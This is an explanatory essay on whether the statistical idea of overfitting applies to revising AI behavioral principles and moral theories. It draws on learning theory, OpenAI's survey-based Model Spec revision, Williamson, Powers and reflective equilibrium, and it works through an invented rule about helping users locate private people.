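# Where the statistical overfitting analogy fails for moral principles

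## Overfitting in statistics, and how AI rules are revised from hard cases

A statistical model overfits when it matches the data at hand, errors included, so closely that it predicts new data worse than a looser fit would. Critics make a similar charge about the rules given to AI systems. Companies that build these systems write behavioral principles, which are sentences in ordinary language that tell a system how to act, and use them to train the system, instruct it or grade its answers. To improve the principles, developers collect hard cases, in which a principle gives a doubtful answer or people disagree. They ask people what the system should do in each case and amend the wording to match. Critics of this practice call the resulting rules overfitted. The strength of that criticism depends on what overfitting means in statistics and on what developers do when they revise a rule.

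### A curve through noisy points

Suppose someone measures a quantity y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The true relation is y = x, but each reading is off by half a unit, and by chance the errors alternate between too high and too low. The readings are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The best-fitting straight line misses each reading by between 0.3 and 0.6. A polynomial of degree five, which has six adjustable coefficients, passes exactly through all six readings.

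The polynomial has a lower training error (the error on the data used for fitting) than the straight line, but it does badly on new data. Halfway between the first two points, where the true value is 1.5, the polynomial gives 0.25. At x = 7, the straight line predicts 6.7 and the polynomial predicts −24.5. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, explains that a polynomial of degree n − 1 can always pass through n points, but refitting it whenever new points arrive may produce wilder and wilder swings instead of the convergence one would hope for. The perfect fit also means that no point ever stands out as a likely mistake, which matters a good deal for moral rules.

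The half-unit errors in this example are noise, which is random error that averaging many measurements reduces. Bias is error in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. If the instrument had always read half a unit too high, the line y = x + 0.5 would have fitted all six readings and every later reading from that instrument, but it would have been wrong everywhere. New data show when a model has fitted noise, but they do not show bias if they come from the same biased source.

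The capacity of a class of models or rules is the number of different patterns of answers it can produce. The higher the capacity, the more easily the class can fit any data, including noise. Counting coefficients gives only a rough measure of capacity. A sine wave has just three adjustable numbers, as Williamson points out, but it can fit all sorts of data if its waves are narrow enough. A model with too little capacity also fits badly. For example, a straight line can't follow data that really curve.

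The standard check for overfitting is to set some data aside during fitting and test the model on them afterwards. Rules can be tested the same way, on held-out cases. *Biting Bullets*, an essay on Williamson's work, gives the example of a biologist with 100 measurements of plant growth and a 100-parameter model that reproduces all of them. Testing the model on a new plant immediately reveals the problem. The essay also mentions penalties for complexity, which justify adding a parameter only if it really improves the fit.

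Recent work on machine learning complicates the textbook account of overfitting. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) defines overfitting as fitting the noise, and calls it benign when it doesn't harm prediction. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted three problems with polynomials of degree 2, polynomials of degree 15, and polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that increased with the degree of each term. The penalized version matched or beat the others on every problem and at every dataset size. High capacity alone therefore doesn't show that a model is overfitting, since a flexible class of models can predict well when combined with a preference for its simpler members.

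### The guarantee for a finite class of rules

Learning theory puts a number on the danger. Let H be a finite class of rules, |H| the number of rules in it, and n the number of examples. Each example carries a label, the answer attached to it in the dataset. The examples are independent and identically distributed, which means that they come separately from one unchanging source and that none affects another. Choose δ, the chance of failure one is prepared to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

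true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

True error is the share of new examples from the same source on which the rule gives the wrong label.

Guestrin (2013), in *Learning Theory*, derives the result in two steps. The first step considers a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. The rule gets each example right or wrong, so estimating its error is like estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. By a standard inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). People who fit rules to data, however, pick the rule that looks best on that data. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the first step doesn't apply to a rule picked this way, because the choice depends on all the examples together and the rule's errors on them are no longer independent. The second step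 therefore bounds the probability that at least one of the |H| rules has a true error more than ε above its training error. This probability is at most |H| times the bound for one rule. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

A class built from twenty optional clauses, each of which a drafter may include or leave out, contains 2^20 rules, a little over a million, so ln|H| is 13.86. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00. For 50 examples the added term is √(16.86/100), or about 0.41, so the guarantee still allows a rule that matches all 50 labels to be wrong on up to about 41% of new cases. For 1,000 examples the term falls to about 0.09. One more optional clause doubles the number of rules but adds only 0.69 to ln|H|, so with 1,000 examples a few extra clauses barely change the term.

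The figure is an upper limit, so a large added term shows only that the data cannot rule out overfitting. H must also contain every rule the drafter might have written if the data had been different, which for free English prose is a very large class. Wilson gives a version of the bound that can handle such a class. Before seeing the data, one assigns each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. Equal weights reproduce the original formula. If a short rule had a weight of one half, its added term at 50 examples would be about 0.19 instead of 0.41. In this sense, a preference for short rules has a mathematical basis, provided that it was chosen before seeing the data.

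Held-out cases work for a related reason. They played no part in writing the rule, so the bound for a single rule applies and ln|H| drops out. With fifty held-out cases, the added term is about 0.17.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- One fixed source produces both the cases used for fitting and the cases that come later.
- The draws are independent, so nobody picks the next case because of how the rule did on the last one.
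- The labels are fixed. The right answer to a case does not change between fitting and use, or because of the fitting.
- Each rule gives a definite output for each case, so that one can count its errors.

The guarantee still holds when labels are noisy, but it then covers agreement with more labels of the same kind, including the mistaken ones.

### How developers revise principles

In the best-documented recent example, OpenAI revised its Model Spec after a survey. The Model Spec is the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the procedure.

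Researchers first selected synthetic prompts for which the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion, and generated four candidate answers to each. Three represented different realistic views of how to respond, and the fourth came from the company's GPT-4o model. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same study, lists twelve Model Spec principles that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy and the targeted manipulation of political views.

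About 1,000 people in 19 countries then each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked the four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself. To find where people's rankings differed from the Model Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers by applying the text. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

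Two methods turned the gaps into amendments. In the automated method, a reasoning model read the disagreements and proposed new wording, the ranker applied it, and the proposals that raised agreement with the crowd were kept. In the other, a researcher read all the responses together and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that the crowd would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed all the proposals internally against safety policy and against risks the survey didn't reveal, such as manipulation at scale. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

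The automated method is close to literal curve fitting, because it scores candidate wordings by how well they agree with a set of verdicts and keeps the ones that score higher. The published account doesn't mention holding back any rankings to test the chosen wordings, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants. Internal review is harder to describe in statistical terms, because the reviewers rejected or postponed changes for reasons that are not in the data.

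Hitzig and colleagues did run an out-of-sample test, but on a different product of the study. From the participants' responses they built a rubric for each prompt, a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. The full rubrics averaged 15.4 items, and a condensed version kept at most four. To avoid testing the rubrics on the answers that had inspired them, the team generated new answers to 140 of the prompts and had 982 people rank them, 297 of whom were new to the study. The full rubrics put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, and the condensed ones 76%, so the eleven or so additional items per prompt did not improve agreement on new answers. Because the test reused the study's prompts, it cannot show how well a rule written for one situation works in another.

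Developers can also automate the search for cases. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent a scenario that breaks a given rule, write an amendment to cover it, and repeat. Ten rounds expanded a set of 128 rules for robots from about 12,500 characters to about 298,000 and raised its agreement with human labels on separate test cases from 85.6% to 87.7%. Ten rounds on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics tripled their length and lowered agreement from 85.1% to 81.5%. The human labels were used to score the finished rules, not to write the amendments, so the drop is not evidence of overfitting to human verdicts. It does suggest that amending a rule to cover every counterexample is an unreliable way to improve it.

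Some pipelines include safeguards against overfitting. In *RLIE* (2025), a language model writes classification rules in plain text and revises them on the examples they currently get most wrong. Revision stops once performance on separate validation data no longer improves. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against company policy, human reviewers exercised similar caution. When a rule fired correctly on a contract where they saw no need for action, they left the rule unchanged and recorded an exception for that contract, because an amendment could have made the rule too narrow for later contracts.

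### A rule about finding people

In an invented example, a developer starts with the rule "do not help a user locate a named private person" and collects verdicts on six cases, five of which are clear. Applying the rule strictly would mean refusing all six users, which agrees with only two of the five clear verdicts. The developer considers two replacements.

The long version has one exception per case. Do not help a user locate a named private person, except:

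1. a process server (someone who delivers court papers) looking for the person named in them;
2. an adoptee looking for a birth parent, unless that parent has asked for no contact;
3. a patient looking for an estranged brother as a marrow donor;
4. a user trying to reach an ex-partner, but not by way of the ex-partner's new address;
5. a tenant looking for an absent landlord;
6. a reporter looking for an official, but not at home.

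The short version reads: "help only where the person sought could reasonably accept the purpose."

| Case | Verdict | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process server | Help | Help | Arguably refuse |
| Adoptee whose birth mother asked for no contact | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Patient seeking an estranged brother as a marrow donor | Help | Help | Help |
| User wanting an ex-partner's new address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
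| Tenant seeking an absent landlord | Help | Help | Help |
| Reporter seeking an official's home | Split | Refuse | Unclear |

The long version matches all five clear verdicts. The short version arguably doesn't match the first, since few people welcome a lawsuit. One could reply, though, that anybody can reasonably accept having to answer to a court. No rule can match the sixth verdict, because half the raters will disagree with whatever the rule requires.

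Suppose one new user asks where an ex-partner works, and another, who needs a kidney, wants to find an estranged cousin. Read literally, the long version permits an answer to the first user, because its fourth exception excludes only the new address. It requires refusing the second, because no exception mentions cousins or kidneys. If raters would treat these users like the ex-partner and the marrow patient in the original set, the long version is wrong in both cases, while the short version is right. The long version fits incidental details of the original cases, such as the word "address", much as the polynomial fitted the half-unit errors.

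Its perfect score also means little. Six yes-or-no cases allow 2^6 = 64 patterns of verdicts, and a drafter could have written exceptions to match any of them. Even if H contained only those 64 rules, the added term for six examples would be about 0.77. The short version has no guarantee either, since the added term for six cases would still be 0.50 even if the developer had written that version down before seeing any verdicts.

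The short version still conflicts with the first verdict, on the process server. A statistician who trusts the straight line can ignore one reading that lies off it, and is often right to. But the developer has to decide whether the verdict is a mistake that a good rule should ignore or a correct judgment that shows the short version is wrong, and the six cases don't settle which it is.

### Where the comparison is in dispute

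Carried over to moral rules, the statistical vocabulary lines up as follows. The target is whatever the fitted rule is supposed to match.

| In statistics | In revising a rule |
|---|---|
| Example | Hard case |
| Label | Recorded verdict |
| Class H and its capacity | All the wordings the developer might have adopted |
| Training error | Share of the collected verdicts that the rule contradicts |
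| True error | Share of verdicts it would contradict on cases the system meets later |
| Noise | Raters' chance slips, which average out |
| Bias | A leaning that the raters share |
| Held-out data | Cases kept back during drafting |
| Target | A moral truth, a population's verdicts or considered judgment |

People who accept the comparison and people who reject it disagree on several points. The first is how the cases are chosen. The developer picked the adoptee and reporter cases because they were difficult, but the statistical guarantee holds only if cases are drawn from the same source as the requests users will actually make. The second is the kind of error. A mistaken verdict on the process server could be one rater's lapse or a prejudice that most raters share, and fitting the verdicts less closely helps only with the lapse. The third is whether there is a truth to fit. The curve estimates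 a true relation, but philosophers disagree about whether anything similar lies behind verdicts on the birth mother's wishes.

A fourth difficulty is that raters may change their minds about the landlord after reading the proposed rule, while instrument readings stay the same. The last dispute concerns the interpreter, the person or model that reads a rule and decides what it requires in a case. A polynomial gives one number for each x, but a phrase like "could reasonably accept" gives no answer until someone applies it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that different readings of the same wording can make AI systems behave inconsistently.

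## The case that moral principles can be overfitted

Critics who call a moral rule overfitted start from the fact that people make mistakes about right and wrong, so any large set of moral verdicts will contain errors. In *Why health is not special*, an economist's article about errors in moral intuitions on health care, Hanson (2002) treats intuitions as data and moral principles as the curve fitted to them. People who expect a lot of error in their data should prefer a simpler curve, so Hanson concludes that people who expect a lot of error in their intuitions should prefer simpler principles that depend less on context.

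Hanson had in mind whole regions of suspect data. Anyone who gives such a region little weight has to draw the curve through it using the data on either side, which gives the curve fewer bends. For example, a developer might think that sympathy for families distorts every verdict about relatives. They would then discount the verdicts about the adoptee and the marrow patient, and extend to relatives whatever rule fitted the tenant and the ex-partner. Hanson wrote that this kind of discounting "might, but need not" lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Whether it does depends on how broad a set of intuitions one distrusts.

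The argument doesn't require morality to be simple. Suppose the true relation between x and y is a curve of degree five, and someone measures y once at each whole number x from 1 to 6, with independent random errors whose standard deviation is 0.5. A fitted polynomial of degree five has the right form, but it passes through every reading, so it includes all the noise. Its average squared distance from the truth at those six points is 0.5², or 0.25. A fitted straight line has two coefficients instead of six, so noise contributes only a third as much squared error, 0.083, but the line also has some error because the truth isn't straight. The line is closer to the truth on average as long as the typical gap between the true curve and the best straight line is less than about 0.41. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, that limit rises to about 0.82.

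More data weaken the argument. With a hundred readings at each point, the line does better only if the gap is less than about 0.04. A simple rule can therefore be the better guide to a complicated morality while verdicts are few or unreliable, but it loses that advantage as reliable verdicts on varied cases accumulate.

### Why one bad verdict can do lasting damage

Williamson describes the insistence on matching every verdict as "error-fragile", a term he borrows from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg for methods in which a single mistake can have catastrophic effects. If scientists abandoned a theory for good as soon as anyone reported an observation against it, a faulty observation would sooner or later make them discard even the true theory. Real scientists often keep an established theory and treat a conflicting result as an anomaly to explain later. Williamson argues that many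 philosophers are uncomfortably close to the scientists who give up too soon, because they treat a theory as refuted once it conflicts with a convincing verdict on one hypothetical case.

The danger grows with the number of cases. Suppose a developer has 50 verdicts, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even a correct rule would contradict at least one verdict 92% of the time, and two or three on average. A developer who keeps amending the rule until it fits every verdict will usually turn a correct rule into an incorrect one. Better raters help, but even at 99% reliability, the chance that all 50 verdicts are right is only about 61%. If errors tend to occur together, an error-free set is more likely, but a set with any errors will probably have many.

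Williamson thinks taking more care doesn't solve the problem. Consulting other people catches one person's lapse, but people also answer questions by heuristics, which are quick, often unconscious methods that work most of the time. When everyone relies on the same heuristic, everyone makes the same mistake, and thinking harder may only mean applying the heuristic more carefully. His summary of his book in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* gives an example that bears on ethics. People weigh reasons by adding up those on each side, which gives wrong results when reasons affect one another. For instance, a user's worry about an ex-partner's health might count in favor of helping, but not if the user has also threatened the ex-partner. Errors of this kind tend in the same direction, and opponents of the analogy doubt that simpler rules protect against them.

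Williamson's remedy is to limit a theory's degrees of freedom, the parts that one can adjust independently to fit the data. A theory with few adjustable parts can't fit every wrong verdict, so some of them will conflict with the theory, and people can investigate those. Anyone who holds such a theory has to accept some conflict between it and the verdicts. *Biting Bullets* contrasts philosophers who accept this, such as utilitarians who would push one person in front of a trolley to save five, with moral particularists, who hold that there are no defensible moral principles. Particularists can accept every verdict they find convincing, but they can't explain any of them by a general principle.

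Williamson's main example of overfitting in philosophy is the search for definitions of words like "know". On one well-known definition, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and most philosophers judged that these people didn't know. Philosophers then spent decades repairing the definition, adding an "or" when it left out a case it should have covered and an "and" when it covered a case it should have left out. Each repair tended to cause a failure somewhere else, and the definitions grew more complicated without converging. Williamson compares this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles, or circles upon circles, whenever a planet wasn't where their model predicted. The long version of the rule about finding people has the same structure, since its second exception admits adoptees and then excludes those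 whose birth parent has asked for no contact.

Williamson doesn't conclude that every awkward verdict is a mistake. He argues that anyone who defends the original definition of knowledge by saying that a heuristic misleads people about Gettier's cases must identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why the word "know" would still refer to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt. He also thinks that the original definition, though short, was already a little overfitted, because it joins conditions that have no fruitful connection with one another.

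### Moral models and moral laws

Audrey Powers's *Moral Overfitting*, in *Philosophical Studies*, applies the complaint about overfitting to ethics. Powers first distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A moral law is a true generalization without exceptions, and on the standard view it helps make particular acts right or wrong. A moral model takes descriptive facts about a case and predicts what is right or wrong in it, but does not help make the prediction true.

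Powers compares moral models to the biologists' model of the cell membrane, which predicts what can enter a cell even though biology may have no laws without exceptions. Models can simplify, and two useful models can contradict each other. For example, some utilitarians believe the right act is the one that actually has the best results. They can still use "do what you foresee will have the best results" as a model, because they expect it to give the right answer most of the time even though they think it is false as a law. A behavioral principle for an AI system is closer to a model than to a law, because developers want it to pick out good answers and don't suppose that their wording makes those answers good.

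The data for a moral model are pairs of a case description and the answer the model should give. In one familiar pair, the case is a doctor who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and the answer is that this would be wrong. Powers has no objection to fitting a model to that pair. Her example of a bad fit comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. That principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, so it seems to condemn a marriage contract that puts the wife under her husband's authority. Kant accepted such contracts on the grounds that the husband was superior. Powers treats this claim as an extra parameter that makes a general principle yield the verdict people around Kant took for granted. She is describing the resulting theory and doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

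Powers finds four harms in overfitting:

1. It encourages unprincipled choices. The builder adds a part because it gives the desired answer, and then credits the theory with a success that the addition guaranteed.
2. It makes a fit uninformative, because the same procedure could have matched almost any verdicts. It also suggests connections that don't exist, such as one between being a wife and owing obedience.
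3. It leads to bad predictions. The claim about husbands also implies that unequal incomes and inequality in public life are acceptable.
4. It hides bad data. A theory that adapts to every verdict never conflicts with a false one.

The fourth harm gives Powers an argument that doesn't depend on already knowing which verdicts are false. Kant apparently couldn't see that this verdict was false, but he could have seen that a simple and general principle needed a special clause to accommodate it, and taken that as a reason to doubt it. He would have had to notice the problem from the structure of the theory, because neighbors who shared the prejudice would have agreed with the clause in new cases too.

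Powers thinks that much of today's moral philosophy also risks overfitting, and her main example is the trolley problem. In the basic case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Philosophers look for a principle that gives the right answer in both cases, and revise it when someone finds a counterexample. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases, many with further variations. In one of Kamm's cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers finds similar habits in writing on self-defense and moral responsibility. She allows that philosophers might have made all the right choices about which parts to add to their principles,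 but thinks this unlikely in a field with no accepted practice for guarding against overfitting.

### Choosing which cases to fit

The standard statistical remedies are hard to apply in ethics, as Powers admits. It isn't clear how to choose which cases to hold out, or whether philosophers have enough good ones to spare. Comparing several models doesn't help much, because they agree on easy cases and disagree on the ones people want to settle. Bad predictions are also hard to recognize. A forecaster who predicted clouds can look up and see a clear sky, but nobody can look up whether the bystander should divert the trolley. Developers who only want to predict what people will say have an easier task because they can collect fresh rankings, as Hitzig and colleagues did, but those rankings can't show whether the people are right.

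Powers also gives simplicity a smaller role than Hanson and Williamson do. They would accept a looser fit to get a simpler theory. Powers would let simplicity decide only between models that are equal in every other relevant respect, and she adds that it is hard to know which respects are relevant. Her own remedy is to be selective about the cases.

Telling people to fit only the correct verdicts amounts to telling them to get better at ethics, and ignoring intuitions would leave most philosophers with no way to check a theory. Powers therefore looks at how people construct the cases. When she gives students five minutes to invent Gettier cases, they nearly always succeed, which suggests that the cases share a simple recipe. One proposed recipe is to take a reasonable belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, and then add good luck that makes it true. Powers recommends prioritizing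 cases that come from a simple recipe and call for the same kind of moral evaluation.

The recipe "someone can harm one person to save many" produces both the bystander case and the footbridge case. A model built for such choices should handle both, and its builder should revise it if it is clearly wrong about either. The tractor case needs extra ingredients, so if the model gives a bad answer there, the mistake may have been applying it to that case at all. Someone looking for an exceptionless moral law couldn't set the tractor case aside in this way. Powers doesn't say how to tell when a recipe is too complicated, and she accepts that some strange cases may matter a great deal for other reasons.

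That gap is serious because a developer who dislikes the verdict on some case could describe the others in a way that makes that case look like an oddity. "Someone can harm one person to save many" is short partly because it leaves out how the harm comes about, which many people think distinguishes the bystander case from the footbridge case. The proposal works best if the developer writes the recipe down before seeing any verdicts.

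### Neural networks with more parameters than data

Large neural networks seem to contradict the advice to limit degrees of freedom, since they have enormous numbers of parameters and often predict very well. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 review by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, illustrates this with fits of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to data generated from a polynomial of degree 3. The fits of degree 3 and 1,000 predict well, while the fit of degree 20 predicts badly. In this pattern, called double descent, prediction error rises and then falls again as the number of parameters increases.

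When a model has far more parameters than data points, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. The usual fitting procedures seem to favor smooth fits even without an explicit rule requiring them, which researchers call implicit regularization. Wilson's experiment with degree-15 polynomials used a penalty to impose a similar preference explicitly. Dubova and colleagues say it is still an open question how well models with so many parameters do in entirely new settings. They also report little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at some tasks where human behavior is hard to predict, such as forecasting whether offenders will reoffend.

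Williamson replies that these successes concern prediction, whereas philosophers want to understand. An AI system trained on people's answers to a huge number of hypothetical cases might answer new cases much as people would, but it wouldn't supply an intelligible theory of the subject. If heuristics had corrupted some of the answers, the system wouldn't show which ones were false. Williamson also points out that engineers usually train such systems on vast amounts of mostly accurate data.

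This reply helps Williamson more than it helps Powers, who values moral models largely because they predict what is right. It also gives limited help to critics of AI rules, because a developer may accept a rule nobody finds illuminating if it gives the right answers to users' requests.

The explanation of double descent provides a better reply for the developer's case. Extra parameters do no harm when the fitting procedure favors smooth solutions, but adding an exception for each objection has no such effect. Each exception settles one case without changing how the rule treats similar ones, which is why the long version helps the marrow patient but not the user who needs a kidney. Double descent does refute the general claim that a rule with many parts must predict badly. A long rule might do well if its drafters required similar treatment for similar cases.

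### Whether simplicity itself does the work

One can also accept that simpler models often predict better and deny that simplicity is the reason. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject. His main example is the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule for choosing between models. It gives each model the score

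ln L − d,

where L is the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data and d is the number of adjustable parameters. The model with the highest score wins.

Norton applies the criterion to 100 coin tosses. One model fixes the chance of heads at one half. It has no adjustable parameters, so its score is 100 × ln(1/2), or −69.31, however many heads come up. The other model sets the chance of heads to whatever value best fits the data. After 55 heads, that value is 0.55, which raises ln L to −68.81, but subtracting 1 for the adjustable parameter gives −69.81, so the fair-coin model scores higher. After 40 heads, the adjustable model scores higher, at about −68.30 after the penalty. The fair-coin model scores higher whenever the number of heads is from 43 to 57.

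The derivation of the penalty assumes that the true chance of heads is one the model allows, and that the tosses are independent and numerous. From these assumptions one can calculate how much the best-fitting value's success on the data used to choose it overstates its success on new data. The correction is one unit per parameter. The derivation does not assume that the world is simple, even though the penalty looks like a reward for simplicity.

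Norton also shows how easily one can get around a count of parameters. One can fit a model with two parameters, note the best value of one, and define a new model with that value built in. The new model has only one parameter, so it scores better on the criterion, although the fit is the same. He warns against extending the lesson from noisy measurements to the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's, where random error wasn't the main issue. Williamson's comparison with epicycles is open to the same objection.

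Williamson concedes much of this. He says that counting parameters is only a rough guide, and that a mathematical trick can pack any number of them into one. Scientists whose data fitted both a sine wave and a cubic equation would choose the cubic, though it has one more parameter, unless they had reason to expect waves. That reason would be a background fact, so the example supports Norton. Williamson doesn't expect philosophers to be able to count degrees of freedom in most theories, and he thinks it takes experience in a field to recognize when there are too many. He also notes that anyone who overfits can offer the defense that "the subject may just be complicated".

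Counting components is especially unreliable for rules in ordinary language. Dubova and colleagues distinguish between having few meaningful components and being able to fit few patterns of data, both of which can be called "simple". The physical theory of quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. Similarly, the long version of the rule about finding people has six exceptions but gives a literal reader a definite answer in most cases. The short version has one condition, but "could reasonably accept" is compatible with many patterns of verdicts, so it may be simpler only in the first sense.

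Critics of AI rules can accept Norton's account if they can name the background facts they rely on. They can point out that verdicts contain some errors, that drafters write exceptions after seeing the verdicts, and that later users will differ from earlier ones in incidental ways. Even without facts about how simple morality is, this is enough to justify suspicion of a rule with one exception per case. It isn't enough to derive an exact penalty like Akaike's, because a file of hard cases doesn't meet the assumptions behind that penalty.

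### The two versions of the rule

If each of the five clear verdicts about finding people is independently 95% reliable, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. The long version can't help the developer find a wrong verdict, since its exceptions would have matched whatever the raters said. The short version conflicts with the verdict on the process server, which at least gives the developer a reason to recheck that case.

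Defenders of the analogy, however, give the developer only limited grounds to ignore that verdict. In Powers's sense, a simple recipe might be "a user gives a reason for finding a private person who may not want to be found." This recipe generates the case of the process server as well as those of the adoptee, the patient, the ex-partner and the tenant. Only the reporter's case needs a further ingredient, that the person sought holds public office. On Powers's advice, the developer could drop the exception about reporters but should take the process server's case seriously.

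Williamson's conditions lead to the same conclusion. To dismiss the verdict, the developer would have to explain what misled the raters. If the explanation is that they defer to anyone acting in an official role, the developer would need separate evidence of this, such as raters approving of officials whose purposes are plainly improper. Without such evidence, the verdict remains a reason to amend the rule.

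The developer could add a narrow amendment, "or where the user is a process server", or a broad one, "or where the user needs to reach the person to pursue a legal claim". Each adds one clause, but they differ in what they predict. Williamson's examples suggest how to compare them. Around 1960 the logician Saul Kripke added a parameter for possible worlds, or ways things could have been, to the formal study of "possibly" and "necessarily". Williamson counts this as real progress because the addition soon proved useful in linguistics, computer science and economics. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* he criticizes later additions that responded mainly to apparent counterexamples and found fewer uses elsewhere. By that standard, a new clause should also get cases right other than the one that prompted it.

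The developer also has to count the rejected wordings. Someone who tried twenty phrases and kept "could reasonably accept" because it agreed best with the six verdicts has hidden a parameter in Norton's way. Choosing among twenty phrases adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the ln|H| term in the guarantee for a finite class of rules. That is slightly more than four optional clauses would add, although the finished rule has only one.

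The broad clause about legal claims makes predictions that could turn out wrong. It permits help for a parent owed child support or a worker owed wages, and raters may well agree. It also permits help for a violent ex-partner who has filed for custody. If raters would refuse that user, the developer learns that the clause needs a limit. A developer who had written only the exception for process servers would not have had to consider that case.

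## The case that moral principles are not fitted to data

Hanson, Williamson and Powers all treat verdicts as fallible evidence for or against a principle. Other philosophers deny that principles and verdicts are related this way. If some of these philosophers are right, calling a moral principle overfitted is a confusion, while the views of the rest only change what it means for a principle to fit.

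### Changing the verdicts as well as the principle

A statistician fitting a curve adjusts the curve but not the data, whereas philosophers using reflective equilibrium, a widely used method in moral philosophy, revise both principles and verdicts until they agree. Nelson Goodman was the first to describe the procedure, which he applied to logic. People justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and they justify the rules by showing that the rules agree with the inferences people accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, people may revise either. In a passage quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman admits that this looks circular but calls the circle virtuous.

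John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgments, which people reach when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin points out in *The Original Position* (1973) that people hold some of these judgments more firmly than others. Most people are more certain that a state must not execute its own innocent citizens than that it must not kill innocent foreign civilians in war, so an argument could more easily change their minds about killing foreign civilians.

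A moral principle must also be acceptable in its own right, not just fit our convictions. Dworkin imagines someone discovering that a single policy, keeping one social class in power, lies behind a group of familiar moral convictions. The policy fits the convictions perfectly, but nobody would adopt it as a moral principle for that reason. Unless some more respectable principle also fits, the discovery discredits the convictions. In curve fitting, a close fit by itself never counts against the data.

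Norman Daniels widened the method to include background beliefs, such as theories about what people are like and what morality is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the aim as coherence among the widest set of beliefs, with revision possible at every level. In the example about finding people, the short version of the rule arguably conflicts with the verdict on the process server. A developer who follows Daniels would also consider their belief that courts couldn't protect anyone's rights if people could escape lawsuits by being hard to find. That belief supports the verdict however many raters gave it, so the developer has a reason to change the rule's wording.

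Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argues that reflective equilibrium is ordinary scientific method under a new name. Scientists also reject data that don't fit their theory as noise or attribute them to interference, and they change the theory when they can't plausibly do either. What they find plausible depends partly on the theory they already hold and on what they know about how the experiment produced the data. If Cummins is right, a principle in reflective equilibrium has to fit background beliefs as well as verdicts, but it can still be overfitted.

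The method also does little to correct bad verdicts when a person's other beliefs support them. Someone could have shared the verdict of Kant's neighbors on unequal marriage contracts, believed that husbands were superior, and held a theory of human nature on which women needed guidance. Those beliefs are coherent, so no conflict would have prompted a revision. Defenders can reply that the method is an account of when beliefs are justified, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, and that a justified belief can be false. But defenders who reply this way concede that a principle in perfect equilibrium may give wrong answers.

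### Dworkin's astronomer and judge

Cummins's comparison with science assumes that a verdict is a kind of observation. Dworkin questions that assumption by describing two models of moral reasoning. In one, the "natural" model, principles of justice describe a moral reality that people discover, as they discover the laws of physics, and verdicts are observations of it. People who reason this way work out principles from verdicts, as a naturalist works out the shape of an animal from fragments of its bones.

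On the "constructive" model, the person resembles a sculptor who carves the animal that best fits a pile of bones, without assuming that such an animal exists. Dworkin's legal example is a judge who hears a claim based on a right to privacy that no court has yet recognized. The judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and also settle the new case. The judge treats the earlier decisions as requirements that the new principle has to meet, rather than as observations of moral reality, because courts have a responsibility to be consistent with their past decisions.

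The natural and constructive models differ on whether to keep a verdict that no available principle can accommodate. Dworkin imagines an official who thinks it unjust to punish an attempted murder as severely as a successful one, but also thinks that guilt depends only on what a person intended. The natural model supports keeping both convictions and trusting that some undiscovered principle reconciles them, as an astronomer keeps clear observations that no theory yet explains. On the constructive model, the official has to give up the inconsistent position for now, even while hoping to find better principles later, because officials shouldn't act on convictions that they can't account for in a general theory.

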